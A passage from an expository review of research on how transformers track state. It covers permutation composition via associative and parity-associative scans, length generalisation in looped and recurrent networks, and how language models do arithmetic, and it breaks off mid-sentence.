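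The scan does more total work than the sequential method. The three layers here perform seven, six and four compositions, or 17 altogether, while composing from left to right takes seven. For 100 permutations, the scan needs seven layers, and layer l performs 100 − 2^(l−1) compositions. The total is 99 + 98 + 96 + 92 + 84 + 68 + 36 = 573, nearly six times the sequential method's 99, but the scan takes seven rounds instead of 99 serial steps.

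The parity-associative method computes each result in two parts. The network first finds the result's parity within a few layers by counting odd permutations. It then uses a scan to find the rest, the "parity complement", which identifies the result among the orderings with that parity. Li and colleagues added this method to explain what they saw in trained models, and knew of no earlier proposal for it.

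### The traces each method would leave

To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read the final ordering and its parity from each layer, and used a form of activation patching called prefix patching. They took two sequences that differed only in the first permutation, so the final orderings differed too. They ran the model on the second sequence, but at one layer they replaced the activations at all positions up to some point with those from the first sequence. If the output changed to the first sequence's answer, the replaced activations still carried the information about the first permutation that the rest of the computation needed.

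In the worked example, the first permutation affects the answer at position 8 through position 1 in the input, position 2 after the first layer, position 4 after the second and position 8 after the third. The stretch that must be restored therefore doubles with each layer. In a sequential network it would grow by one position per layer.

| Method | Sequence lengths solved by layer l | Where probes find the parity | Stretch that must be restored |
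|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | About l | With the ordering, if at all | Grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | All, after a fixed number of layers | At all lengths, after a fixed number of layers | The first position at early layers; later patches have no effect |
| Associative | About 2^l | With the ordering, if at all | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | About 2^l | At all lengths, after a few layers | Doubles if the two answers have the same parity; otherwise the whole sequence, once the network has computed the parity |

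In a parity-associative network, once the last position holds the parity of the altered sequence, patching earlier positions to restore their original values can correct only the complement. If the answers for the original and altered sequences differ in parity, the model then gives an ordering with the wrong parity. Averaged over many pairs of sequences, patching the middle layers restores about half of the correct answer.

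### Two mechanisms in trained models

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each of S3 and S5 and set a tenth aside for analysis. In most experiments, they started from Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to predict the ordering after every permutation. They also used other sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, with and without earlier training on text.

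The patching results fell into two clusters, one matching the associative pattern and the other the parity-associative pattern. Models could fall into different clusters even when their training runs differed only in the order of the data. The probe results agreed with the patching results. In both types of model, the accuracy of the probe for the ordering rose roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, the parity became readable in the early layers. On S3, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct ordering a probability of one third, as expected when only the parity is available, because three orderings share each parity. In associative models, probes found the parity only in the final layer or not at all.

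The attention patterns showed the same division. Parity-associative models had early heads that attended almost exclusively to odd permutations. On S3, the clearest such head gave odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in an associative model did so at more than 3 per cent. On S5, the figures were 84 and 6 per cent. In associative models, the strongest connections formed a rough tree that reached further back with each layer.

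Neither the sequential nor the parallel method appeared. A 12-layer network that adds one permutation per layer can combine only 13 of the 100, so a strictly sequential solution was impossible and its absence is no evidence of which methods training tends to produce. The absence of the parallel method on S3 is more informative, because a network of this size could implement it.

Li and colleagues caution that their signatures don't prove a network runs an associative scan. Such a network should show the doubling pattern, but so might one that computes something more complicated. Patching shows where the information is at each layer, but not how the layer combines it. The tree in the attention patterns also had redundant and crossing branches, which the researchers suspect belong to several overlapping trees.

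### Why the parity version fails sooner

Both types of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy fell sharply. Associative models began to get the ordering and the parity wrong at the same length, and they generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. Parity-associative models got the ordering wrong first and still predicted parity accurately on longer sequences, so their first errors come from the complement rather than the count of odd permutations.

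In parity-associative models trained on S3, the internal vectors for the six orderings form a triangular prism. The three even orderings are at the corners of one triangular face and the three odd orderings are at the corners of the other, and each edge between the faces pairs an even ordering with an odd one. The pairs vary from model to model. In one example from Li and colleagues, the two orderings in each pair put the third object in the same place, so that object's position and the parity together determine the full ordering.

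Such a summary works for a finished sequence but is awkward to use in a scan. Suppose the first half of a sequence leaves the third object in position 2. To combine the halves, the network must find where the second half sends the object in position 2, but the summary of the second half records only where it sends the object in position 3. For example, [1 3 2] and [3 1 2] both send position 3 to position 2, but [1 3 2] sends position 2 to position 3, while [3 1 2] sends it to position 1. Only the parity of the second half on its own distinguishes them, and the network would have to compute that from the parities at two points in the sequence.

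In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) prove a general version of this obstacle. A summary can be combined with another of the same kind, with no further information, only if it sorts the group into the cosets of a normal subgroup. Parity meets this condition, but the position of a single object does not. This is one plausible reason for the weakness that Li and colleagues observed. They describe the rule for combining complements only as brittle and perhaps based on heuristics or memorisation. On S5 they could not separate the complement into a few clean directions.

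### How training settles on a mechanism

The two types of model differ early in training. In associative models, accuracy on the ordering and on the parity rises together, first for short sequences and then for longer ones. Parity-associative models first learn the parity over all 100 steps, and only then start to get the full ordering right for longer and longer sequences. After 10,000 training steps, the difference is clear enough for the researchers to classify a model by its errors. Associative models also tend to learn faster and reach a lower final error.

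Model size had little effect on which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they were pretrained and the parity version if they were not. The two architectures differ in several ways, including how they encode position, and the experiments do not establish which difference matters.

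Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a model learned by first training it on another task. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative mechanism. This was true even of pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the associative one. In another experiment, the researchers first trained new models to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, in which each of four "topics" favoured certain permutations. These models always went on to learn the associative mechanism. Documents made of random permutations had no such effect, so practice with the symbols alone does not explain the result.

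Training on short sequences first did not determine which mechanism a model learned. Of five GPT-2 models trained on sequences of 10, then 25, then 50 and then 100 permutations, two learned the associative mechanism and three learned the parity-associative one. All five handled 25 permutations perfectly, but only the associative models generalized from 25 to 50 without further training.

Some networks learn to track only the parity over long sequences. Zhang and Li trained small transformers, most with four layers, from scratch on many groups. On S4, the orderings of four objects, one such network could track the exact ordering only for the first nine permutations after five million training updates. At positions 17 to 100, it reached 99.7 per cent accuracy on the parity. When it got the parity right, it picked the right ordering 8.3 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among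 the 12 orderings of that parity. Shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed such networks' predictions beyond the point where exact tracking stopped, so they had kept little more than a count.

Counts of this kind can track more than parity. A4, the group of 12 even permutations of four objects, divides into three classes of four, and a count modulo 3 identifies the class. One of Zhang and Li's networks predicted the right class 99.96 per cent of the time and the right permutation 24.98 per cent of the time. No such count exists for A5, and accuracy there stayed at chance.

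Four layers are too few to combine 100 permutations in pairs, so the failure on S5 is unsurprising. But the networks also failed to learn the constant-depth solutions that exist for S3, S4 and A4. The form of the input may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues' four-layer transformers tracked a car with four stations almost perfectly. The car's eight states form a group that Zhang and Li's networks also failed on. The car's inputs were two elementary moves, while Zhang and Li drew theirs from the whole group, so their networks had to learn how each of the eight symbols breaks down into turns and drives. This explanation is tentative because the training set-ups differed in other ways too.

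### Learning composition from easy and hard examples

A network may have enough layers for a solution and still fail to learn it. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, analysed a task that makes the gap precise. The input contains k permutations σ_1, …, σ_k of N objects and a starting position x. The network must compute

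(σ_k ∘ π_k ∘ ⋯ ∘ σ_1 ∘ π_1)(x),

where π_1, …, π_k are hidden permutations that stay the same throughout training and never appear in the input. The hidden ones stand for background knowledge. If a text states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, a reader needs to know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays. When k is a power of two, a transformer with log2(k) + 1 layers can solve the task by doubling, much as in the scan.

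Wang and colleagues prove that training on full-length examples alone is hard for learners that have access only to approximate averages over the data. Such learners are a standard stand-in for gradient descent, the usual method of training networks. They need a number of examples or a running time that grows like N^(ck), for some constant c > 0. Roughly kN·log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations, so the difficulty is computational. A network that has learned most but not all of the hidden permutations gives answers nearly unrelated to the right ones, so the training signal does not show that it is getting closer.

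Including examples with fewer steps removes the obstacle. Wang and colleagues prove that if training starts with one-step examples, then moves to two steps, four steps and so on, the number of examples needed is only polynomial in N and k. In each stage, one layer learns to combine two results from the layer before. Mixing all the lengths from the start also works, because a layer receives almost no training signal until the one before it has learned its part, so the layers still learn in order. In a test with k = 4, a standard transformer learned the task from a mixture of one-, two- and four-step examples, but not from four-step examples alone.

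These results help to explain how Li and colleagues' models could learn at all. Their training data contained the correct ordering after every permutation, so each sequence of 100 also supplied an example of length 1, one of length 2 and so on. The models learned to handle shorter sequences before longer ones. Liu and colleagues had found that transformers became less accurate on S5 as labels became rarer. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents permutation composition as a Python session in which print statements reveal the state between changes to the variables. Certain recurrent networks did well on this version of the task, but transformers failed.

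Wang and colleagues' lower bound concerns the whole class of hidden permutations, so it does not apply directly to S5, whose composition rule is one fixed table. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that most hardness results have this limit, since they show that some function in a class is hard to learn but not how hard a particular function is.

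Breaking long problems into short ones also helps learners that write out their steps. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that the number of labelled states a learner needs to simulate an automaton for T steps grows more slowly than any power of T if the learner chooses which states to ask about, learns short stretches and joins them. Their analysis assumes that each step depends only on the current state and symbol, so it does not cover a transformer that reads the whole sequence in one pass.

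### Objects and boxes in ordinary text

Li and colleagues left open whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in words. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on short texts about seven boxes. A text lists what each box contains, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The models had no special training for the task.

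The models did not appear to keep an updated record of the boxes' contents. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word predicted whether a mentioned object was in the queried box with nearly 90 per cent accuracy (chance is about 50). Probes for the location of every object, regardless of the queried box, stayed below 30 per cent (chance is about 12). The box's earlier contents were not readable in earlier layers, though they would be if the model applied the instructions one after another, layer by layer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the question has specified a box.

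This differs from the scan that Li and colleagues found, probably because of how the box task is worded. Its instructions name the objects to be moved, which Tang and colleagues suspect makes models less likely to update states. In most of these texts, the last sentence that mentions the apple is enough to locate it, as in the memory unit that keeps only the latest write. Permutations refer to positions instead, so finding an object requires knowing where all the earlier moves left it. An exact solution to the box task could therefore be shallow without composing any moves.

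The models used a cruder method. When a text said to remove an object, the model tagged the object's name, making it a less likely answer for every box. This gives the right result in the original test because each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in other cases. They wrote texts that put a hat in Box 3, said to remove the hat from Box 0, and then asked what was in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the object in 84 per cent of such texts, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. When a text removed an object and then put it into another box, CodeLlama-13B omitted it 62 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 1 per cent.

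Erasing the tag inside the smaller model restored the missing object in 66 per cent of the failures of the first kind, but in only 24 per cent of those where an object returned. When an object returns, the model also has to get the order of the instructions right. The evidence for the tag is much stronger with these interventions than with the probes alone. The evidence against an updated record is weaker, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form.

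*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) takes a more favourable view, based only on the models' behaviour. Their accuracy on naturalistic stories fell as situations grew more complex, as it does in people, and rose with model size. Performance held up when the objects had invented names or were improbable in the setting, so familiar word associations do not explain it. Tang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because a model that looks up the relevant sentences when asked can also handle an invented word.

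*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* suggests where looking things up stops being enough. On its benchmark, openly available pretrained models did well on constants set once, did clearly worse on variables that later lines overwrite, and failed completely on the hardest level, which includes S5.

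## State tracking on inputs longer than those seen in training

A network trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols may learn a method that doesn't extend to the 41st, rather than a rule for a single update that it can repeat for an input of any length. Researchers usually check which it has learned by testing it on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues' transformers failed such a test while an LSTM passed it, and both permutation mechanisms that Li and colleagues identified lost accuracy beyond about the training length. Several studies from 2026 investigate why, either by measuring how much data each architecture needs or by giving transformers the serial steps they lack.

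### The cost of learning each length

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, argue that lacking a step-by-step rule is a disadvantage even on input lengths seen in training. A recurrent network has to update its state as each input arrives, because it cannot look back later. A transformer can always recompute the state from the whole input, so it is under no pressure to learn a reusable update. The paper calls this pressure towards a reusable update an "induction bias", after the induction step in a mathematical proof.

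The main task is to add a sequence of numbers modulo m, so the running total has m possible states. With m = 2, this is the light switch. The researchers compared three kinds of training signal:

- **Final answer only.** The network reads the sequence and gives the total.
- **Totals written afterwards.** The network reads the whole sequence and then writes out the running totals one by one, as a chain of thought.
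- **A total at every input.** The network gives the running total as it reads each number.

For each combination, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly, testing on new sequences from the same range of lengths. The search took more than 200,000 training runs. The table shows how many sequences the light switch task needed when training mixed all lengths from two up to a maximum. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one.

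| Training signal | Network | Up to 5 symbols | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Transformer | 37 | 549 | Not learned |
| Final answer only | LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| Totals written afterwards | Transformer | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| Totals written afterwards | LSTM | 45 | 692 | 13,400 |
| A total at every input | Transformer | 27 | 313 | 2,000 |
| A total at every input | LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 |

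The LSTM needs only two training sequences when they give the running total at every input, because even two sequences contain about 20 examples of a rule with four cases. The number of sequences the transformer needs rises steeply with length, reaching 11,700 for sequences of up to 30 symbols, and also rises with the number of states. For totals modulo 5 and lengths up to 20, the transformer needed about two million sequences and the LSTM needed 80.

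The LSTM does badly when it has to write the totals afterwards, because it must recover the whole input from a single stored state. Its advantage in the other formats is also less consistent when there are many states. When it tracked totals modulo 100 and wrote one at every input, it needed 13,300 sequences at a maximum length of five and 28,500 at 30. A second recurrent design, the dense state-space model, multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current input. It needed fewer sequences as the maximum length increased over the same range, falling from 16,100 to 6,000.

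To measure whether a network reuses what it learns at one length, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

κ = (N_2 + N_3 + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here N_n is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. If one rule serves every length, learning them together should take far fewer examples than learning each separately, and κ should be well above 1. A value near 1 suggests a separate solution for each length. A value below 1 means the lengths interfere with one another.

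Transformers scored about 1 or less in all three formats. Their lowest score was 0.28, for totals modulo 5 written out afterwards, with lengths up to ten. At that score, one transformer needed about 1,100 examples to learn all nine lengths, while nine separate transformers would have needed only about 300 in total. The LSTM and the dense state-space model scored far above 1 when they did not have to write the totals afterwards. Mamba, a popular recurrent design with a more restricted update, shared little more across lengths than the transformer did. Permutations of five objects showed the same pattern.

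The sharing factor is only indirect evidence of what happens inside the network, since it measures how hard the task is to learn. The score for written-out totals may be low partly because the network has to find the right input. When all sequences have the same length, the number needed for the next total is always the same distance back, and a network can learn that distance. With mixed lengths, the distance varies, so this method fails. A network that relied on it would still be limited to one length, but because it would pick the wrong input at other lengths, even if its method of adding still worked.

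On sequences twice as long as any in training, the transformers scored at or barely above chance in every format. The LSTM with a total at every input was nearly perfect in almost all settings, but it also failed when it had to write the totals afterwards. Recurrent networks therefore don't always learn a rule that works on longer inputs.

### When attention loses the last write

Transformers can also fail on longer inputs when the task has no chain of steps to compress. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) studied a simple language that tests memory. As *mGRADE* (2025) defines it, a sequence alternates between instructions (write, read or ignore) and bits, and the bit after "read" must repeat the bit after the latest "write". In "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the next bit is 1. A small transformer can in principle implement this task, which is the memory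 unit from the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition. Trained transformers still made errors, which the 2023 paper calls attention glitches, on inputs outside their training distribution.

Attention can fail on longer inputs through dilution, in which many slightly relevant positions together receive more attention than the single important one. Suppose the score of the right position exceeds every other score by 10. That position gets about 96 per cent of the weight among 1,000 positions, but only 18 per cent among 100,000. A network that attends to just one position avoids dilution, but its position codes may leave too small a gap between the best score and the runner-up.

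Later work offered remedies. *PaTH Attention* (2025) replaces fixed position codes with transformations that accumulate over the tokens between two positions. It proves that, for any length n, two such layers with the right weights can solve the task with accuracy above 1 − 1/n^100. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) cites a proof that state-space models can handle the original language exactly, and proposes a harder version in which the network must restore earlier values.

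### Feeding each result to the next token

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, but it doesn't feed its top-layer output at one position into the bottom layer at the next. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds this connection. It divides eight layers between an encoder, which processes all tokens in parallel, and a decoder, which processes them in order. At each token, the decoder combines the encoder's output with its own final output from the previous token. With four decoder layers, 256 tokens form a chain of 1,024 layers, although each token passes through only eight.

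The researchers trained this network on sequences of 32 moves of five objects, where each move either swapped two objects or changed nothing. On sequences of 256 moves, the version with four decoder layers gave the correct final ordering 97.3 per cent of the time, averaged over three runs. An ordinary eight-layer transformer was correct 0.85 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible orderings. On the light switch task, two versions trained on at most 40 symbols made no errors on sequences of 256, while the transformer did no better than chance.

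These gains came from the feedback, since without it accuracy on both tasks was near chance from length 64 onwards, however the layers were divided. But feedback slows the decoder, which must process even a known prompt token by token. Zhang and colleagues tested a compromise that updates the feedback only once every four tokens. In a timing test on one processor, training steps ran 2.27 times as fast. Accuracy fell from 100 to 99 per cent on 64 switch symbols, but from 100 to 19.6 per cent on 64 swaps. This is probably because four switch presses can be counted in parallel, while four swaps have to be composed in the right order before the next update.

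The improvement has limits. At 512 swaps, accuracy averaged 55.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 25.8 points between runs. When the inputs could be any of the 120 permutations instead of single swaps, every version stayed near chance. That task requires a network to learn 14,400 combinations of ordering and move, compared with 1,320 for swaps, and training lasted only 2,000 steps. Feedback didn't solve addition either. All the models learned to add numbers of up to eight digits, but at 32 digits they averaged only 15 to 17 per cent accuracy on the answer tokens.

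### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers gain extra serial steps by passing the whole sequence through the same block of layers repeatedly. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained a looped transformer on two to ten swaps of coloured balls among five owners. The model ran its block once per swap, and its only training signal was the final arrangement. The table shows the percentage of arrangements that a one-layer block got entirely right for each way of presenting the swaps and their positions in the input.

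| How the input describes a swap | Position codes | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | None | 100 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| One token | Wave-shaped | 100 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Several words | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several words | Wave-shaped | 100 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Three of the four versions mastered inputs of the lengths seen in training, but only one did well on slightly longer inputs. Ordinary position codes tie the operation to positions the network has seen. But without any codes, the network cannot learn swaps described in several words in this set-up, perhaps because it cannot tell which words belong together. Codes that repeat every two swaps did best with a six-layer block, averaging 27.3 per cent on 20 to 40 swaps against 19.3 per cent without codes, but the results of individual runs overlapped.

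The best looped network, a wider one with four layers in its block, reached 35.1 per cent on 20 to 40 swaps. An equally wide transformer with 12 separate layers scored zero. On 40 to 80 swaps, every network was near chance. Running the loop more often helped a little. In one model, 25 per cent more loops raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0 to 29.4 per cent, while tripling the number of loops raised it only to 24.4 per cent. This suggests that the loops gradually refine an answer rather than each carrying out one swap.

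### Why long loops break down

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside two kinds of looped transformer to see what goes wrong. In the main task, the network receives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, as in finding the employer of a person's mother. They trained the networks on lists of up to 11 relations, with only the final answer as the training target.

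The two networks had learned different procedures. One kept the current entity at its answer position, and each loop fetched the next relation and updated the entity. In the other, the current entity moved along the list, and each position combined the entity from its left with its own relation. Patching supported both accounts, since when the researchers inserted another entity partway through, the later results often changed to those that followed from the new entity, even beyond the training length.

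The network needs the right entity in a form that the next step can use. In the network whose entity moved along the list, the researchers took an entity that had gone through several further loops. The network's own output layer still read it correctly 97 per cent of the time, but a score for the next step had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a fixed vector, the average difference between fresh and older states, raised the score to 0.698. A probe for the entity alone would not show whether the next step could use it.

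On long inputs, that form deteriorates. On inputs of length 30, the network that kept its entity in one place got only 5.5 per cent of steps 12 to 19 right. Replacing the state at its answer position with the state from the same loop of a run on a length-20 prefix of the same input raised accuracy on those steps to 83.6 per cent. The longer input had therefore damaged the stored state even at steps that both runs shared.

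Neither network recovered reliably from an error. If each step goes wrong with probability h and nothing corrects the error, a sequence of K steps is entirely correct with probability (1 − h)^K. At an error rate of one per cent, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 37 per cent, and the chance of completing 500 is less than one per cent. To complete 512 steps correctly 95 per cent of the time, a network can average at most about one error in 10,000 steps.

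Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR* (for "progress-aligned recurrence"), changed the training to prevent this kind of drift. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model with 24 layers, and looped its middle eight layers. The network was trained to predict, after loop k, the state after the first k moves. After every loop, they also rescaled the network's internal vectors to the size they had after the first loop.

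After training on at most 32 swaps, the model gave the full ordering correctly for 95.5 per cent of 512-swap sequences, averaged over six runs. The Recurrent Looped Transformer scored 55.7 per cent, but the comparison is loose because that network was far smaller and had no pretraining. When the same language model was trained to write out every state as text, it scored 100 per cent at 32 swaps, 35.6 per cent at 64 and 0.8 per cent at 256. Writing out the steps therefore does not guarantee success on longer inputs, as Liu and colleagues had also found.

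Both changes were necessary. In tests with training sequences of up to 16 moves, networks without the rescaling stayed accurate to less than twice that length. With the rescaling but only the final answer as a target, the best run stayed accurate up to eight times the training length, and the others fell well short. With both changes, all three runs stayed accurate up to 16 times the training length, the longest tested.

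The method is also fragile. At 512 swaps, accuracy fell to almost nothing if the network ran a few loops too many, so it must either be given the number of swaps or learn when to stop. A learned stopping rule lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Results on larger models varied widely between runs. For a model with seven billion parameters, the best of three runs had perfect accuracy at 16 times the training length, but the average was 80.7 per cent.

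Wang, Hu and colleagues trained networks on A5 from two starting points. Those that started from the ordinary pretrained model reached 16 times the training length. The network that started from a model that had already learned to solve up to 16 moves in a single pass reached only about 1.4 times the training length; it kept its one-pass shortcut and never learned the step.

### Shared weights or just more depth

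Looping a transformer's layers adds depth and makes every step use the same weights, and most of these comparisons change both at once. Jung and colleagues matched the computation of their looped and ordinary transformers at the training lengths. On 30 swaps, however, the looped transformer applied its single layer 30 times, while the ordinary one still had seven layers.

Sharing weights across steps should matter by itself. In a network with separate layers that takes one step per layer, layer 5 learns the update only from what happens at step 5, and no layer is trained for steps beyond the last. In a looped network, every step of every example trains the same weights, and a longer input requires applying them more times. These weights also have to work on their own output, which makes solutions that depend on the step number harder to learn.

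*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) compared networks that all applied 12 layers but had between one and 12 distinct sets of weights. With the same total number of parameters, the network with 12 separate layers did worst on sequences longer than those in training. On A5, all nine runs with three or more sets failed to learn the task, while those with fewer sets succeeded. When the network kept its full width, however, separate weights seemed to help slightly.

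Reusing weights isn't always necessary for learning the harder group, although the paper concludes that it is. Liu and colleagues' transformers learned A5 at length 100 with seven layers that didn't share weights. These models were trained with labels at every position and without this limit on parameters.

*Inside the Loop* (2026) compared a network that runs four layers eight times with a network of 32 separate layers. The task was to follow a permutation hop by hop. In one setting, the 32-layer network never got past the first hop in three runs, while the looped network, with an eighth of the parameters, solved six hops in one of its three runs. No network that applied eight layers or fewer solved the task, so depth was still necessary. The looped network's advantage came partly from training successfully over a wider range of learning rates.

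Wang, Hu and colleagues enlarged the core of their language model to 32 separate layers, for 48 in total, but the model still did not generalize to even twice the training length. Looping the core a random number of times, without a target for each step, did little better. Sharing weights lets a network repeat a rule, but training still has to make that rule correspond to a step of the problem.

### Correct answers without the intermediate states

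Success on longer inputs doesn't prove that a network follows every step. Liang and colleagues also trained their networks to start from a number s and repeatedly replace it with s·x + 1 modulo M, where x is the next number in the input. Suppose M is 50 and two successive inputs are 10 and 5. The first gives 10s + 1, and the second gives 50s + 6, which equals 6 modulo 50 for any s. Inputs before those two no longer affect the result, just as earlier inputs stop mattering when the walker hits a wall.

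When M is prime, only multiplication by zero can turn different states into the same state, so the network cannot rely on other multiplications to merge them. The network that kept its state in one place worked on longer sequences for every composite M tested, but for only one of the three primes, 11. At M = 50, it gave correct answers on longer sequences even though the researchers could barely read the states from its activations until near the end. The network did not need the earlier states, though they may have been present in a form that the output layer could not read.

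Every swap affects the final ordering, so a network that reliably outputs the correct ordering after 512 swaps must have taken all of them into account.

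## Addition and multiplication inside language models

Adding long numbers on paper is another step-by-step procedure with a shallow equivalent. Column addition works from right to left because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. In 4,758 + 5,246 = 10,004, the carry from the rightmost column causes a carry in every other column. If the 8 were a 3, the sum would be 9,999, so the first digit of an answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs.

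A network can work out all the carries in parallel if it first adds the two digits in each column separately. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more sends a carry to the left, one that adds up to 8 or less does not, and one that adds up to 9 passes on any carry it receives. The carry into any column therefore depends only on the nearest column to its right that does not add up to 9. The carry is the value stored in the memory unit from the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, and each column that does not add up to 9 overwrites it. In principle, a transformer with a few layers can add numbers of any length this way.

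Many language models receive a multi-digit number as a single token rather than as separate digits. Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, has a token for every whole number up to 999. To answer 226 − 68, it has to produce the token for 158 in a single forward pass. This allows parallel methods that involve no carries. For example, if a model can estimate a sum with an error of less than 5 and separately find its last digit, the two results determine the answer. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

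### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had special training in arithmetic. They prompted the models with bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four arithmetic operations on numbers up to 300. To find which components mattered, they replaced the activations of one attention head or feedforward layer at a time with those from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17.

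In Llama3-8B, only six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 were enough for multiplication. Three of these heads, used in all four operations, copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position, where the model has to answer. Feedforward layers do most of the remaining computation. Probes could recover the answer only at that last position, from about layer 16 of 32.

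The researchers then kept these components, replaced all the others with their average activations, and measured the "faithfulness" of what was left:

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any answer. F is 0 if the selected components do no better than a model with everything averaged out, and 1 if they do as well as the whole model. F averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Because F is based on scores, this doesn't mean that the reduced model got 96 per cent of problems right.

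Within the later feedforward layers, the 200 most important neurons (individual units) per layer, about 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep faithfulness high. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation over 16 layers. There are about 90,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 300, so the neurons cannot be a lookup table with one neuron per problem.

Nikankin and colleagues compared each neuron with a long list of candidate rules. A rule might concern the range of a number or result, its remainder after division, its digits, or whether the two numbers are equal. The problem 226 − 68 meets several such rules on its way through the model:

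- In the first layer, one neuron responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68.
- In the later layers, the rule "the first number is even" applies, because 226 is even.
- In layer 24, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 responds too.

Some of these neurons raise the scores of answers directly, while others supply information that later neurons use. A few loose rules together can single out one number. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

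The procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule. A match required a 60 per cent overlap between the problems that activated the neuron most and those to which the rule applied. This is a fairly loose standard for such a long list of rules, so removing neurons provides stronger evidence. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. In a second test, they chose neurons for each problem based only on which rules applied to it. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons matched to unrelated rules.

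In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more neurons on average had rules that fit the problem when the model answered incorrectly, but together they raised the right answer's score slightly less. The mistakes therefore did not come from a lack of applicable rules. Some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their rule, and others respond but raise the right answer's score only a little.

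The heuristics also developed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from 23,000 training steps to the end of training at 143,000. At each stage, the neurons that remained in the final model accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. But Pythia-6.9B ended training with an accuracy of only 30 per cent on addition and 4 per cent on subtraction. Llama3-8B, which scored 97 and 96 per cent, may have developed differently.

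### Numbers as positions on several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the same kind of computation very differently. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B adding two numbers below 100. With some instructions in the prompt, GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, compared with the 23 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues measured with bare prompts and larger numbers.

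In all three models, the activations for a number a fitted a simple pattern with nine components. One is proportional to a itself. The other eight are the coordinates of a on four circles,

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Adding one to a number moves its point 1/T of the way around the circle with period T. On the circle with T = 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position, and on the circle with T = 2, even numbers lie opposite odd ones. A single circle combined with a steady rise would trace a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a generalised helix.

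To check that GPT-J uses this helix, researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number and then patched in activations for the right one. Patching in the real activations raised the score of the correct sum by 8.34 on average. The nine-component helix raised it by 7.21, although it discards most of the detail in those activations. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the model's activations harmed addition about as much as removing the entire activations.

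On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, as when the hand of a clock moves on by a few hours. The last digit of 36 + 59 gives an example. On the circle with T = 10, 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180 degrees. That is the position of numbers ending in 5. A network that holds only the coordinates can get the same result from the identity

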